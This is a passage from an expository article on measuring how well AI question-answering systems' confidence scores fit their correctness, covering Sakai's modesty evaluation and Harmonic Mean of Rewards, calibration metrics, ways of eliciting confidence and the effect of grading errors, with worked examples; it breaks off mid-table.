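# Measuring the modesty of an AI system's confidence scores: penalising overconfidence and underconfidence

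## What it means for a confidence score to be modest

A question-answering system can return each answer with a numerical estimate of how likely it is to be right. Modesty evaluation grades these estimates. It rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, and it penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. The term comes from Tetsuya Sakai, an information retrieval researcher at Waseda University in Tokyo. The problem of checking stated probabilities against outcomes is older than language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from weather forecasting.

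On July 25, 2025, Microsoft's Copilot assistant answered a question with "ICLR 2025", the name of a machine-learning conference, and put its confidence at 94%. The right answer was SIGIR-AP 2025, an information retrieval conference. *Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses this exchange as an example of overconfidence. One of the paper's sample questions asks which actor starred in a film called *The Manchurian Candidate* and later played Captain America. A system that correctly answered Anthony Mackie with a confidence of only 20% would be underconfident.

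A person who reads the Copilot answer is left with a false belief and, at 94% confidence, sees little reason to check it. A program that accepts only answers above 80% would pass the wrong conference on to its next step and discard the right actor. The second error is easy to overlook because nothing false gets through, but Sakai (2024), in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argues that users and programs may be unable to use a correct answer given with low confidence. Low confidence in a wrong answer, however, is useful because the system can then say "I don't know" instead. Overconfidence and underconfidence may also need different remedies, and a developer who reduces one by worsening the other has not obviously gained anything.

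Both overconfidence and underconfidence occur in practice. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Yet on two of the easier sets, science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest reported confidence lower than its accuracy.

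### Four basic terms

A *confidence score* is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100) that a system gives as the probability that its answer is right. Copilot's answer had a score of 0.94, and the hypothetical Anthony Mackie answer has one of 0.20.

A *correctness label* is 1 if the grader marked the answer right and 0 if wrong. Copilot's answer gets 0 and the answer "Anthony Mackie" gets 1. All-or-nothing labels suit short factual answers much better than summaries, which can be partly right. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) leaves out tasks like summarisation for that reason.

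Confidence scores are *calibrated* when each score matches the share of answers given that score that are right. In the standard illustration, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30% probability occur in the long run. Ten answers given a confidence of 0.8 are calibrated if eight are right, but if only five are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3. The most common summary, Expected Calibration Error (ECE), averages such gaps over groups of answers with similar confidence.

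*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.6 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly, and so does one that gives 0.02 and 0.01, because only the order of the scores matters. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

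Calibration does not guarantee discrimination. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid mentions a forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day. That forecaster is calibrated but gives no information about which days will be wet. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the equivalent for a language model is a constant confidence equal to its overall accuracy. This constant score has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

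Less extreme versions appear in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three sources of confidence: the model's verbal statement, a signal from its internals, and consensus in its behaviour. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart statistically. But the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one, where resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. The three ECEs come from different sets of questions, so comparing them is only approximate.

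### Sorting by outcome and sorting by confidence

"Overconfident" and "underconfident" have two meanings in this literature, and the difference lies in how the evaluator sorts the answers.

Sakai separates a system's answers into right and wrong, then looks at how confident the system was in each group. The system is overconfident on an answer if it gives high confidence to a wrong one, and underconfident if it gives low confidence to a right one. Ideally, every right answer would get a confidence score of 1 and every wrong answer a score of 0. Sakai's measure, the Harmonic Mean of Rewards (HMR), combines the results from the two groups into one number.

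To check calibration, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group, such as all those given 70%, were right. On this basis, *V-ECE* (2026) defines a model as overconfident at a given stated probability if the true probability of the option it favours is lower, and underconfident if the true probability is higher.

A forecaster who answers ten questions with 70% confidence each time and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers given at that confidence are correct. By the outcome definition, however, the same forecaster was underconfident seven times and overconfident three times. Confidence was 30 points below 100% on each right answer and 70 points above zero on each wrong one.

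Whether that verdict is fair depends on what the forecaster could have known. If nothing distinguished the ten questions in advance, 70% was the best honest report, and the faults Sakai's definition identifies reflect missing knowledge, not misreporting. If there were clues, the forecaster ignored them, and perfect calibration does not reveal this. The table compares this forecaster with three others who also got seven out of ten.

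| Confidence scores | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Mean confidence on right answers | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 on five right answers; 0.4 on the other five, two of them right | 0 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 on the seven right answers; 0 on the three wrong ones | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 on the seven right answers; 0.1 on the three wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

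The first three rows are equally well calibrated, although the scores in the first row are useless for deciding which answers to trust and those in the third show exactly which ones to trust. The last row is less well calibrated than the first because its 0.9s should have been 1.0s and its 0.1s should have been zeros, a calibration gap of 0.10 throughout. Judged by outcome, however, the last row is far better than the first, and most people choosing which answers to act on would presumably agree.

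The two meanings also differ in whether a single answer can be called overconfident. In Sakai's sense it can, and the Copilot answer clearly was. In the calibration sense, we would first have to check the other answers that Copilot gave at 94%. If 94 in every 100 of those were right, the conference mix-up was one of the six expected errors, and the score was accurate.

A little arithmetic connects the two. Let *O* be the total confidence placed on wrong answers, and let *U* be the total shortfall from full confidence on right answers. If *k* answers are right, *U* equals *k* minus the sum of the confidence scores on those answers. Subtracting gives

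*O* − *U* = (sum of all confidence scores) − *k*,

and dividing by the number of answers turns the right-hand side into mean confidence minus accuracy. This is how Michael and colleagues, following earlier work in psychology, define overconfidence over a whole set of questions. So the confidence-based figure for a set is what remains after the two outcome-based faults have cancelled against each other. For the 70% forecaster, *O* is 3 × 0.7 and *U* is 7 × 0.3. Both come to 2.1, and the difference is zero.

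Because *O* and *U* partly cancel when confidence and accuracy are averaged, two systems with the same averages can differ in both. Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. If a system with those averages gives 100 answers, each with confidence 0.88, *O* is about 18.5 and *U* about 9.5. If a second system gives every right answer 1.0 and every wrong one about 0.43, *O* is about 9 and *U* is zero. Overconfidence in the calibration sense is 9 points in both cases, but by Sakai's definition the second system has about half the overconfidence of the first and no underconfidence.

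Meteorologists used both ways of sorting long before language models existed. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) starts from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which describes how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. If *f* is the forecast and *x* is the outcome, the joint distribution can be factored in two ways.

Calibration matches the factorization that takes the forecasts as given, which multiplies how often the forecaster issues each forecast, *p*(*f*), by how often each outcome follows it, *p*(*x* | *f*). Sakai's approach matches the one that takes the outcomes as given, which multiplies how often each outcome occurs, *p*(*x*), by how often each forecast came before it, *p*(*f* | *x*). Either full factorization contains all the information about the forecasts. Disagreements arise only when someone reduces one to a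 single number.

*Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) gives an example with real data. Two forecasters estimated the probability of in-flight icing near several large US cities, once as an outlook 12 to 18 hours ahead and once as a short-term forecast 1 to 8 hours ahead. The outlooks averaged 0.52, and icing occurred 52% of the time. The short-term forecasts averaged 0.46, but icing occurred only 35% of the time, so they overstated the risk by 11 percentage points. The short-term forecasts did better when the results were sorted by outcome. They averaged 0.66 when icing occurred and 0.37 when it did not, compared with 0.59 and 0.45 for the outlooks. If "icing occurred" stands in for "the answer was right", the short-term forecasts were more modest in both cases, despite their bias. The comparison is a little loose because the two kinds of forecast covered different periods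 and days. The match between the outlooks' average and the icing frequency also does not prove that the outlooks were calibrated at every level.

Brown uses the gap between the two means to measure discrimination. The gap is 0.14 for the outlooks and 0.29 for the short-term forecasts. Modesty is evidently closely related to discrimination in this sense. It differs from discrimination in the ranking sense because it depends on the size of the scores. A system that gives 0.02 to right answers and 0.01 to wrong ones has a perfect AUROC but is severely underconfident about its right answers.

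Modesty is also separate from accuracy. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026) points out that a system would have a perfect HMR if it answered every question wrongly and reported zero confidence each time.

Psychologists encountered a similar ambiguity. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev and colleagues, 1994) examined an apparent contradiction between two bodies of research on human judgment. One of them analysed people's stated probabilities as a function of the objective ones and generally found underconfidence. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) separates three uses of "overconfidence" in psychology: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and holding beliefs with too much precision. Neither meaning used here involves a comparison with other people.

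### Where the term comes from

"Modesty" first appeared as a criterion in SWAN, a framework for auditing conversational systems that Sakai proposed in 2023. SWAN has 20 criteria plus fluency, which Sakai regarded as solved. *Overview of Papers Contributed to BREV-RAG@SIGIR-AP 2025* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reprints the list. Criterion 9, "Modesty (Confidence)", is whether the system's confidence about a "nugget", meaning a single factual claim, seems appropriate. Correctness and groundedness (whether evidence supports the claim) are separate criteria. The wording doesn't specify what "appropriate" means, and a calibrated 70% would arguably qualify.

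The 2024 paper closed that gap by introducing HMR. Sakai required a measure that always penalises lowering the confidence of a correct answer or raising the confidence of an incorrect one, so the evaluator must separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In 2025, Sakai and colleagues named the approach "modesty evaluation" to distinguish it from calibration. They were then preparing R2C2, a shared task for systems that search a document collection and use a language model to write an answer from what they find.

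*Report on the 1st Workshop on Beyond Relevance-Based EValuation of RAG Systems* (Sakai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes modesty evaluation as an attempt to suppress overconfidence and underconfidence together. It contrasts modesty with "calibratedness", which an earlier paper on AI alignment had listed as an aspect of honesty, and objects that calibratedness ignores the difference between overconfidence and underconfidence. It also distinguishes modesty from "risk of decision", meaning how much harm would follow if the answer were wrong. For example, a system can be justifiably 95% sure of a drug dose, but a 5% chance of error may still be too high given the harm a wrong dose could cause.

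In formal epistemology, "immodesty" means something else. A set of degrees of belief is immodest if it has higher expected accuracy than any alternative, when the expectation is calculated using those same degrees of belief. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (Pérez Carballo, 2023) connects this property with strictly proper scoring rules.

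## Collecting a confidence score and a correctness label for every answer

Every measure of modesty or calibration starts from a list with one confidence score and one correctness label per answer. The evaluator must decide where the scores come from and how to grade the answers. Either choice can change which system, or which method of estimating confidence, ranks highest.

### Four sources of confidence scores

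The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to answer the question and then give a number for how likely its answer is to be right. This works on any system that replies in text, and it is the only option for many widely deployed models.

It is less clear whether the stated number estimates correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and stated their confidence, then saw their own answers and chose whether to pass them on to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without a reasoning stage, stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When the models picked from a labelled scale of ten confidence levels, the difference in AUROC was between 0.05 and 0.26. A score that tracks willingness to commit will be high on wrong answers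 that the model chooses to pass on, which is overconfidence in Sakai's sense.

Token probabilities did better in the same experiment. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. On multiple-choice questions, the calibrated probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated numbers. The model computes these probabilities anyway as it writes the answer, but many commercial services do not return them. They are also harder to interpret for free-form answers because they measure confidence in a particular wording. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer may still split it between "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein".

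Measuring agreement across repeated samples avoids the wording problem. The evaluator asks the same question, say, ten times, groups the replies by meaning and uses the share that match the answer being scored as its confidence score, so seven matches give 0.7. The evaluator doesn't need access to the model's internals, and consensus had much higher resolution than stated confidence in the comparison described earlier. But the model must answer every question ten times, and if it repeats the same misconception each time, it gets a confidence score of 1.

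A developer can train a separate predictor on graded answers to estimate the probability that a new answer is right. The predictor can use the model's internal activations or, for closed systems, only the text. It needs many graded answers, and it may work less well on unfamiliar questions.

Some methods mix these approaches. In one called P(True), the evaluator asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability it assigns to the token "True". *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on nine models. P(True) had the best average AUROC, 0.77, and stated confidence had the worst, 0.63.

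### Eight scores compared on one model

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, studied a common use of confidence scores, in which a program acts on answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person for review. They tested a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on 10,705 questions. All but 164 came from SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer appears in a given passage. The others came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The model got 81% right.

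Four of the eight scores came from predictors trained on about 75,000 graded answers to other questions. One of these, the "head", is a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters that takes the model's internal state at the end of the answer as input. The other three use only the passage, question and answer. The remaining four scores needed no training on these datasets: the average token probability, the output of Laya, a small model built to return probabilities for such decisions, the grade Gemma gave its own answer in a separate call, and the number Gemma stated with its answer.

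The table includes the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the correctness label. Lower is better, and giving every answer a confidence score equal to the overall accuracy would result in a Brier score of about 0.16. The last column is the share of answers the program could accept while keeping the accepted answers at least 95% accurate.

| Source of the score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
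|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Three text-only predictors | 0.80 | 0.23–0.30 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.10 | 9.0–22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Gemma as its own judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| Self-reported score | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |

After rescaling, the Brier scores range from 0.09 for the head to 0.15 for the self-reported score. Before rescaling, the head's Brier score was no better than that of a constant score, although the head ranked answers far better than any other method. Its raw scores were too low. It gave less than 0.5 to 82% of the wrong answers, but also to 24% of the right ones. The self-reported scores were too high, with 91% of the wrong answers getting 0.5 or more.

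Alves and Vermeersch give two reasons why the trained scores came out too low. The first is class weighting. About three-quarters of the training answers were right, so the head's training procedure gave each right answer about a third of the weight of a wrong one, to balance the two groups. If *p* is the true chance that an answer is right and *w* is the weight on right answers, the score that minimises the expected training loss is

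*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

instead of *p*. With *w* = 1/3, an answer with a 75% chance of being right gets a score of 0.50, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.75.

The second reason is that the grader was more lenient at test time, because each training question had one reference answer while the SQuAD test questions had 1.7 on average. When the researchers graded the test answers against a single reference, accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, and the head's squared calibration error fell by about half. Much of the apparent underconfidence therefore came from the change in grading.

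Platt scaling rescales each score by taking its log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), multiplying them by one fitted number and adding another. In theory, class weighting shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, so the added number can undo it. Rescaling keeps the ranking of the answers the same, so it did not improve the self-reported score, which took only eight distinct values and had little ranking information to recover.

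The results for self-reported scores may not carry over to larger models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured an AUROC of 0.88 for the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though on different questions. The head's advantage also shrank on six unfamiliar question sets. It still ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.83, but it could accept only 20.7% of the answers while keeping the accepted ones 95% accurate, even with a threshold chosen on those same question sets' answers.

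Even the untrained scores depend on how they are collected. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over the tokens of the short answer, but 0.64 when averaged over everything the model wrote, including formatting and an explanation. Asking for a score in the same reply also changed the answers. On the six other sets, Gemma's accuracy was 60% when it had to include a score and 65% when it did not. An evaluator can avoid this by asking for the score in a separate call.

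### Scale and wording

Most evaluators ask for a number from 0 to 100, but models use few of those values. Dai and Wang tested six models and found that each used only 15 to 28 distinct values. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

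A coarser confidence scale, 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, helped a little. All seven models in this part of the study improved on metacognitive efficiency, a measure from psychology that compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model's performance on the task would allow. A value of 1 means that no information is lost. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Better separation does not guarantee that a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

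Unusual scales made the reports worse. When the range was 3 to 38, at least 58% of every model's reports were still multiples of five, and one small model gave numbers outside the range 21% of the time. With a range of 60 to 100, the scores stayed near the top instead of spreading out. This affects any measure that uses the size of the scores, because the evaluator must convert them to a range of 0 to 1. A habitual "90" becomes 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 100 but 0.75 on a scale of 60 to 100.

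Rewording the request can also change the score when the answer stays the same. Xia and colleagues wrote seven versions of the request. Some changed the scale, some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", which the researchers converted to numbers from 0.02 to 0.95. GPT-4o's confidence in one answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the version.

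That was an extreme case. Across all nine models, the standard deviation of stated confidence between versions of the prompt averaged about 0.10, ranging from 0.05 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.25 for the smallest model. Stated confidence was the most sensitive to rewording of the five methods, followed by token probability at 0.08. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the researchers reworded the request for a score when testing stated confidence and the request for an answer when testing the other methods. When they reworded only the request for an answer, the figure for stated confidence fell to 0.03. Stability also doesn't make a method good by itself, since a method that always returned 0.7 would be perfectly stable.

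Models seem to have a built-in bias towards certain confidence scores before anyone trains them to report confidence well. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from three models. Fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 0.5, and scores clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced such inflated scores in two small models to a small set of internal components.

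Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, did not remove the habit. One of the three models, Qwen3-8B, was trained with a reward that penalised the squared gap between confidence and correctness. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve, because the model learns only from the scores it produces. If it almost never gives a score of 0.3, it gets almost no feedback on that score. After training, its success rate was 39% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 10% lower.

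### Before or after the reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence stated before the reasoning estimates how often the model would solve the question, because it can depend only on the question. Confidence stated afterwards can also depend on the reasoning and the answer, so it estimates the probability that this particular answer is right.

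Suppose a model solves a problem in six out of ten attempts. Before reasoning, the best confidence score it can give is 0.6 on every attempt. After reasoning, a model that could recognise its mistakes would give 1 to the six right answers and 0 to the four wrong ones.

Confidence scores that reflect only how hard each question is can still look impressive over a whole test. Xia and colleagues simulated questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a scorer that reported each question's success rate as its confidence, regardless of the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. By direct calculation, its mean confidence would be two-thirds on right answers and one-third on wrong ones, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

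Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to report confidence at different points. In their own method, CALIBER, the model reports it twice. They reward the model for matching the first number to its success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second to the correctness of its answer. The table gives results on 1,000 mathematics problems. CALIBER's results use the second number.

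| When the model reports confidence | What training rewards it for matching | 7B: ECE, Brier, AUROC | 30B: ECE, Brier, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before only | Success rate on the question | 0.070, 0.151, 0.681 | 0.023, 0.143, 0.508 |
| After only | Success rate on the question | 0.079, 0.142, 0.793 | 0.039, 0.114, 0.787 |
| After only | Correctness of this answer | 0.092, 0.142, 0.753 | 0.029, 0.110, 0.807 |
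| Both (CALIBER) | Success rate, then correctness | 0.028, 0.130, 0.806 | 0.022, 0.115, 0.797 |

The first two rows differ mainly in when the model reported its confidence, and reporting it after the reasoning improved AUROC considerably for both models. The larger model's before-only score had an excellent ECE but an AUROC close to chance, which suggests that the model reported nearly the same number every time.

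Reporting confidence twice clearly helped the smaller model but made little difference for the larger one on these problems. These figures may slightly overstate how well every method performed, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose which saved version of each model to report. Results on other question sets do not have this weakness, and CALIBER had the lowest ECE in five of six comparisons there. On those sets, the 7B model revised its confidence only modestly, raising it by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and lowering it by 4 points when it was wrong.

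An evaluator who wants to grade answers should use the confidence score the model produces after answering. A score produced before answering is more useful for deciding whether to send the question to that model.

### Grading the answers

The strictest grading rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. It would mark "in 1912" wrong if the reference is "1912". Alves and Vermeersch used a looser rule for SQuAD. They counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer and was not much longer, or if its word overlap with a reference answer was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The length limit stops a model from getting credit by copying the whole passage.

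Grading answers by word overlap can make some confidence methods look better than they are. Some overlap measures penalise long answers even when they are right. The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. A method that uses this probability as its confidence score therefore tends to give low confidence to the same long answers that the grader marks down. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven ways of grading and found that changing the grader changed the ranking of confidence methods.

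Santilli and colleagues show that grading errors unrelated to the confidence scores pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method on average. Errors that correlate with the scores favour some methods. But even unrelated errors can make the ranking of confidence measures unstable, as *MCQA-Eval* (2025) found when it added random noise to the grades.

Using another language model as the judge is now common. On a set of 450 answers, model-based judges agreed best with human grades. Xia and colleagues tell the judge to treat "I'm pretty sure it's X" as equivalent to "X". Without that instruction, a judge might mark hedged answers wrong more often, which would link the grades to the model's expressed confidence. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to judge answers and to produce the confidence scores, since it may make the same mistakes in both roles.

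Some replies contain no answer to grade or no usable score. Finlay and colleagues discard malformed replies before computing their results. Alves and Vermeersch repair them where possible and mark empty answers wrong. Discarding is simpler, but it can favour a system that often gives malformed replies to hard questions, so the evaluator should report how many replies were discarded.

Refusals are harder to handle because it is unclear what the confidence score refers to. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.50 and also responds "I don't know" 50 times. If the grader marks the refusals wrong and the system reports a confidence of 0 for each, mean confidence on wrong answers falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If the system instead reports 0.95 for each, to express confidence in the refusal itself, the mean rises to 0.65. It is safest to count refusals separately and state what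 the score means when there is no answer.

### How grading errors can look like overconfidence

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers. It is right on 900, each with a confidence of 0.95, and wrong on 100, each with a confidence of 0.50. The grader recognises all the wrong answers but marks 27 of the right ones wrong, an error rate of 3%. The "wrong" group now has 127 answers, and its mean confidence is

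(100 × 0.50 + 27 × 0.95) / 127 = 75.65 / 127 ≈ 0.60.

The system appears more overconfident than it is, although its scores have not changed. Mean confidence on right answers is still 0.95. If the grader had instead marked 3% of the wrong answers as right, that mean would have fallen only to about 0.949.

The effect is so lopsided because the group of wrong answers is small, and the effect grows as systems improve. In the table, only the system's accuracy changes, while the confidence scores and the 3% labelling error rate on right answers stay the same.

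| True accuracy | Mean confidence on truly wrong answers | Mean confidence on answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.84 |

A comparison of these three systems would make the most accurate one look by far the most overconfident, though all three are equally modest.

One remedy is to have people grade a sample and estimate how often the automatic grader makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use such a sample to correct measured accuracy. In the example, knowing that the grader recognises 97% of right answers would be enough to recover the true number of right answers, 873 / 0.97 = 900. Correcting mean confidence also requires assuming that the grader's mistakes do not depend on the confidence score. The correction also has to suit each system. Fiedler (2026),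 in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying one correction to two models can reverse their ranking if the grader's error rates differ between them.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. It accepted 668 as published, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or reference answer had been wrong. The models' confidence was strongly associated with such errors, so some of their apparent miscalibration on the original test may have come from its errors.

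Checking confident answers that were marked wrong is a good way to find grading errors. In the worked example, checking every answer marked wrong with a confidence above 0.9 would find all 27 errors. But an evaluator who checks only those answers will correct errors that count against the system and miss any that count in its favour, so the evaluator also needs to check a random sample of the answers marked right.

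## Computing the rewards and their harmonic mean

Once every answer has a confidence score and a correctness label, HMR takes a few lines of arithmetic. Sakai starts with the totals *O* and *U* from the earlier comparison with calibration. If *p*(*i*) is the confidence score on answer *i*, on a scale of 0 to 1, then

*O* = the sum of *p*(*i*) over all wrong answers,

*U* = the sum of 1 − *p*(*i*) over all right answers.

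Tao, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Responses*, draw the answers as bars on a scale from 0 to 1. *O* is the sum of the bar heights for the wrong answers, and *U* is the sum of the distances from the tops of the bars to 1 for the right answers.

A longer test produces larger totals, so Sakai divides each total by the size of its group and subtracts the result from 1:

R_O = 1 − *O* / (number of wrong answers),

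R_U = 1 − *U* / (number of right answers).

R_O, the reward for avoiding overconfidence, is 1 minus the mean confidence on wrong answers. R_U, the reward for avoiding underconfidence, is the mean confidence on right answers. Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If a system gets everything right, it has no wrong answers to be overconfident about, so Sakai sets R_O to 1. Similarly, R_U is 1 if the system gets everything wrong.

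The last step combines the two:

HMR = 2 R_O R_U / (R_O + R_U).

If both rewards are 0, the formula would divide by zero, and Sakai sets HMR to 0.

### Why a harmonic mean

With an ordinary average, a high reward can make up for a low one. Sakai compares a system whose rewards are both 0.5 with one that has an R_O of 0.9 and an R_U of 0.1. Both average 0.5, but HMR is 0.50 for the balanced system and 0.18 for the other. Information retrieval researchers have long combined precision and recall in the same way, in a score called the F-measure. HMR also has a weighted version, as the F-measure does, for when one fault matters more than the other.

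The aim is to stop developers from reducing one fault by worsening the other. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, found this trade-off when they told five language models to adopt different personalities while judging how relevant passages were to search queries. Confidence was high in both right and wrong judgments with a highly conscientious persona. A highly neurotic persona lowered confidence in wrong judgments, but often in right ones too. A persona with low conscientiousness gave the best balance and the highest HMR.

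The harmonic mean only partly discourages raising one reward at the expense of the other. Suppose a system has an R_O of 0.2 and an R_U of 0.9, for an HMR of 0.33. If its developer subtracts 0.1 from every confidence score, R_O rises to 0.3, R_U falls to 0.8, and HMR rises to 0.44, although the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Further shifts of this kind raise HMR until the two rewards are equal, and lower it after that.

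### Sakai's nine-question example

In Sakai's first example, system X answers nine questions with three options each. It assigns a probability to each option, picks the most likely one, and uses that probability as its confidence score. Systems Y, Z and W give the same answers as X, but with one or two scores changed for the worse. The changed scores are in bold.

| Question | Correctness label | X | Y | Z | W |
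|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.6** | **0.6** |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.8 | **0.7** | 0.8 | **0.7** |
| 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

X is wrong on questions 3 and 5, so *O* = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and R_O = 1 − 1.0/2 = 0.500. Its seven right answers fall short of full confidence by 0.6 twice, 0.4 twice and 0.2 three times. That makes *U* = 2.6 and R_U = 1 − 2.6/7 = 0.629. Then

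HMR = (2 × 0.500 × 0.629) / (0.500 + 0.629) = 0.557.

| System | Change from X | *O* | *U* | R_O | R_U | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | None | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.500 | 0.629 | 0.557 |
| Y | Less confident in a right answer | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.500 | 0.614 | 0.551 |
| Z | More confident in a wrong answer | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.400 | 0.629 | 0.489 |
| W | Both | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.485 |

Each change lowers HMR, as Sakai wanted. HMR falls much more for Z than for Y, partly because Z's score moved by 0.2 and Y's by only 0.1. Even a rise of 0.1 on question 3 would have lowered HMR by 0.032, compared with 0.006 for Y. This is because X has only two wrong answers, so each one counts for half of R_O, while each right answer counts for a seventh of R_U, and because the harmonic mean responds more strongly to the lower reward, which here is R_O.

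Sakai proves that HMR behaves this way in general. If one reward stays at *c* while the other falls from *a* to *b*, HMR falls by

2*c*²(*a* − *b*) / ((*c* + *a*)(*c* + *b*)).

This is positive unless *c* is zero. Lowering confidence in a right answer or raising it in a wrong one therefore never improves HMR, and doing both always lowers it. The exception matters in practice because when a system is fully confident in all its wrong answers, HMR is zero regardless of its confidence in its right answers.

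In the calibration sense, X is underconfident by 0.18 over the whole set, since its mean confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.78. The totals also point to underconfidence, since *U* is 2.6 and *O* is only 1.0. Sakai concludes from the two rewards that X is more overconfident than underconfident, because the rewards are averaged separately over wrong and right answers. On average, X's confidence was 0.50 too high on a wrong answer and 0.37 too low on a right one, but X gave far more right answers, so its total underconfidence was larger.

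### The same confidence on every answer

If a system gives every answer the same confidence *p*, R_O is 1 − *p* and R_U is *p*. The rewards add up to 1, and

HMR = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Accuracy has dropped out of the formula, provided that the system gets at least one answer right and one wrong.

| Confidence on every answer | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
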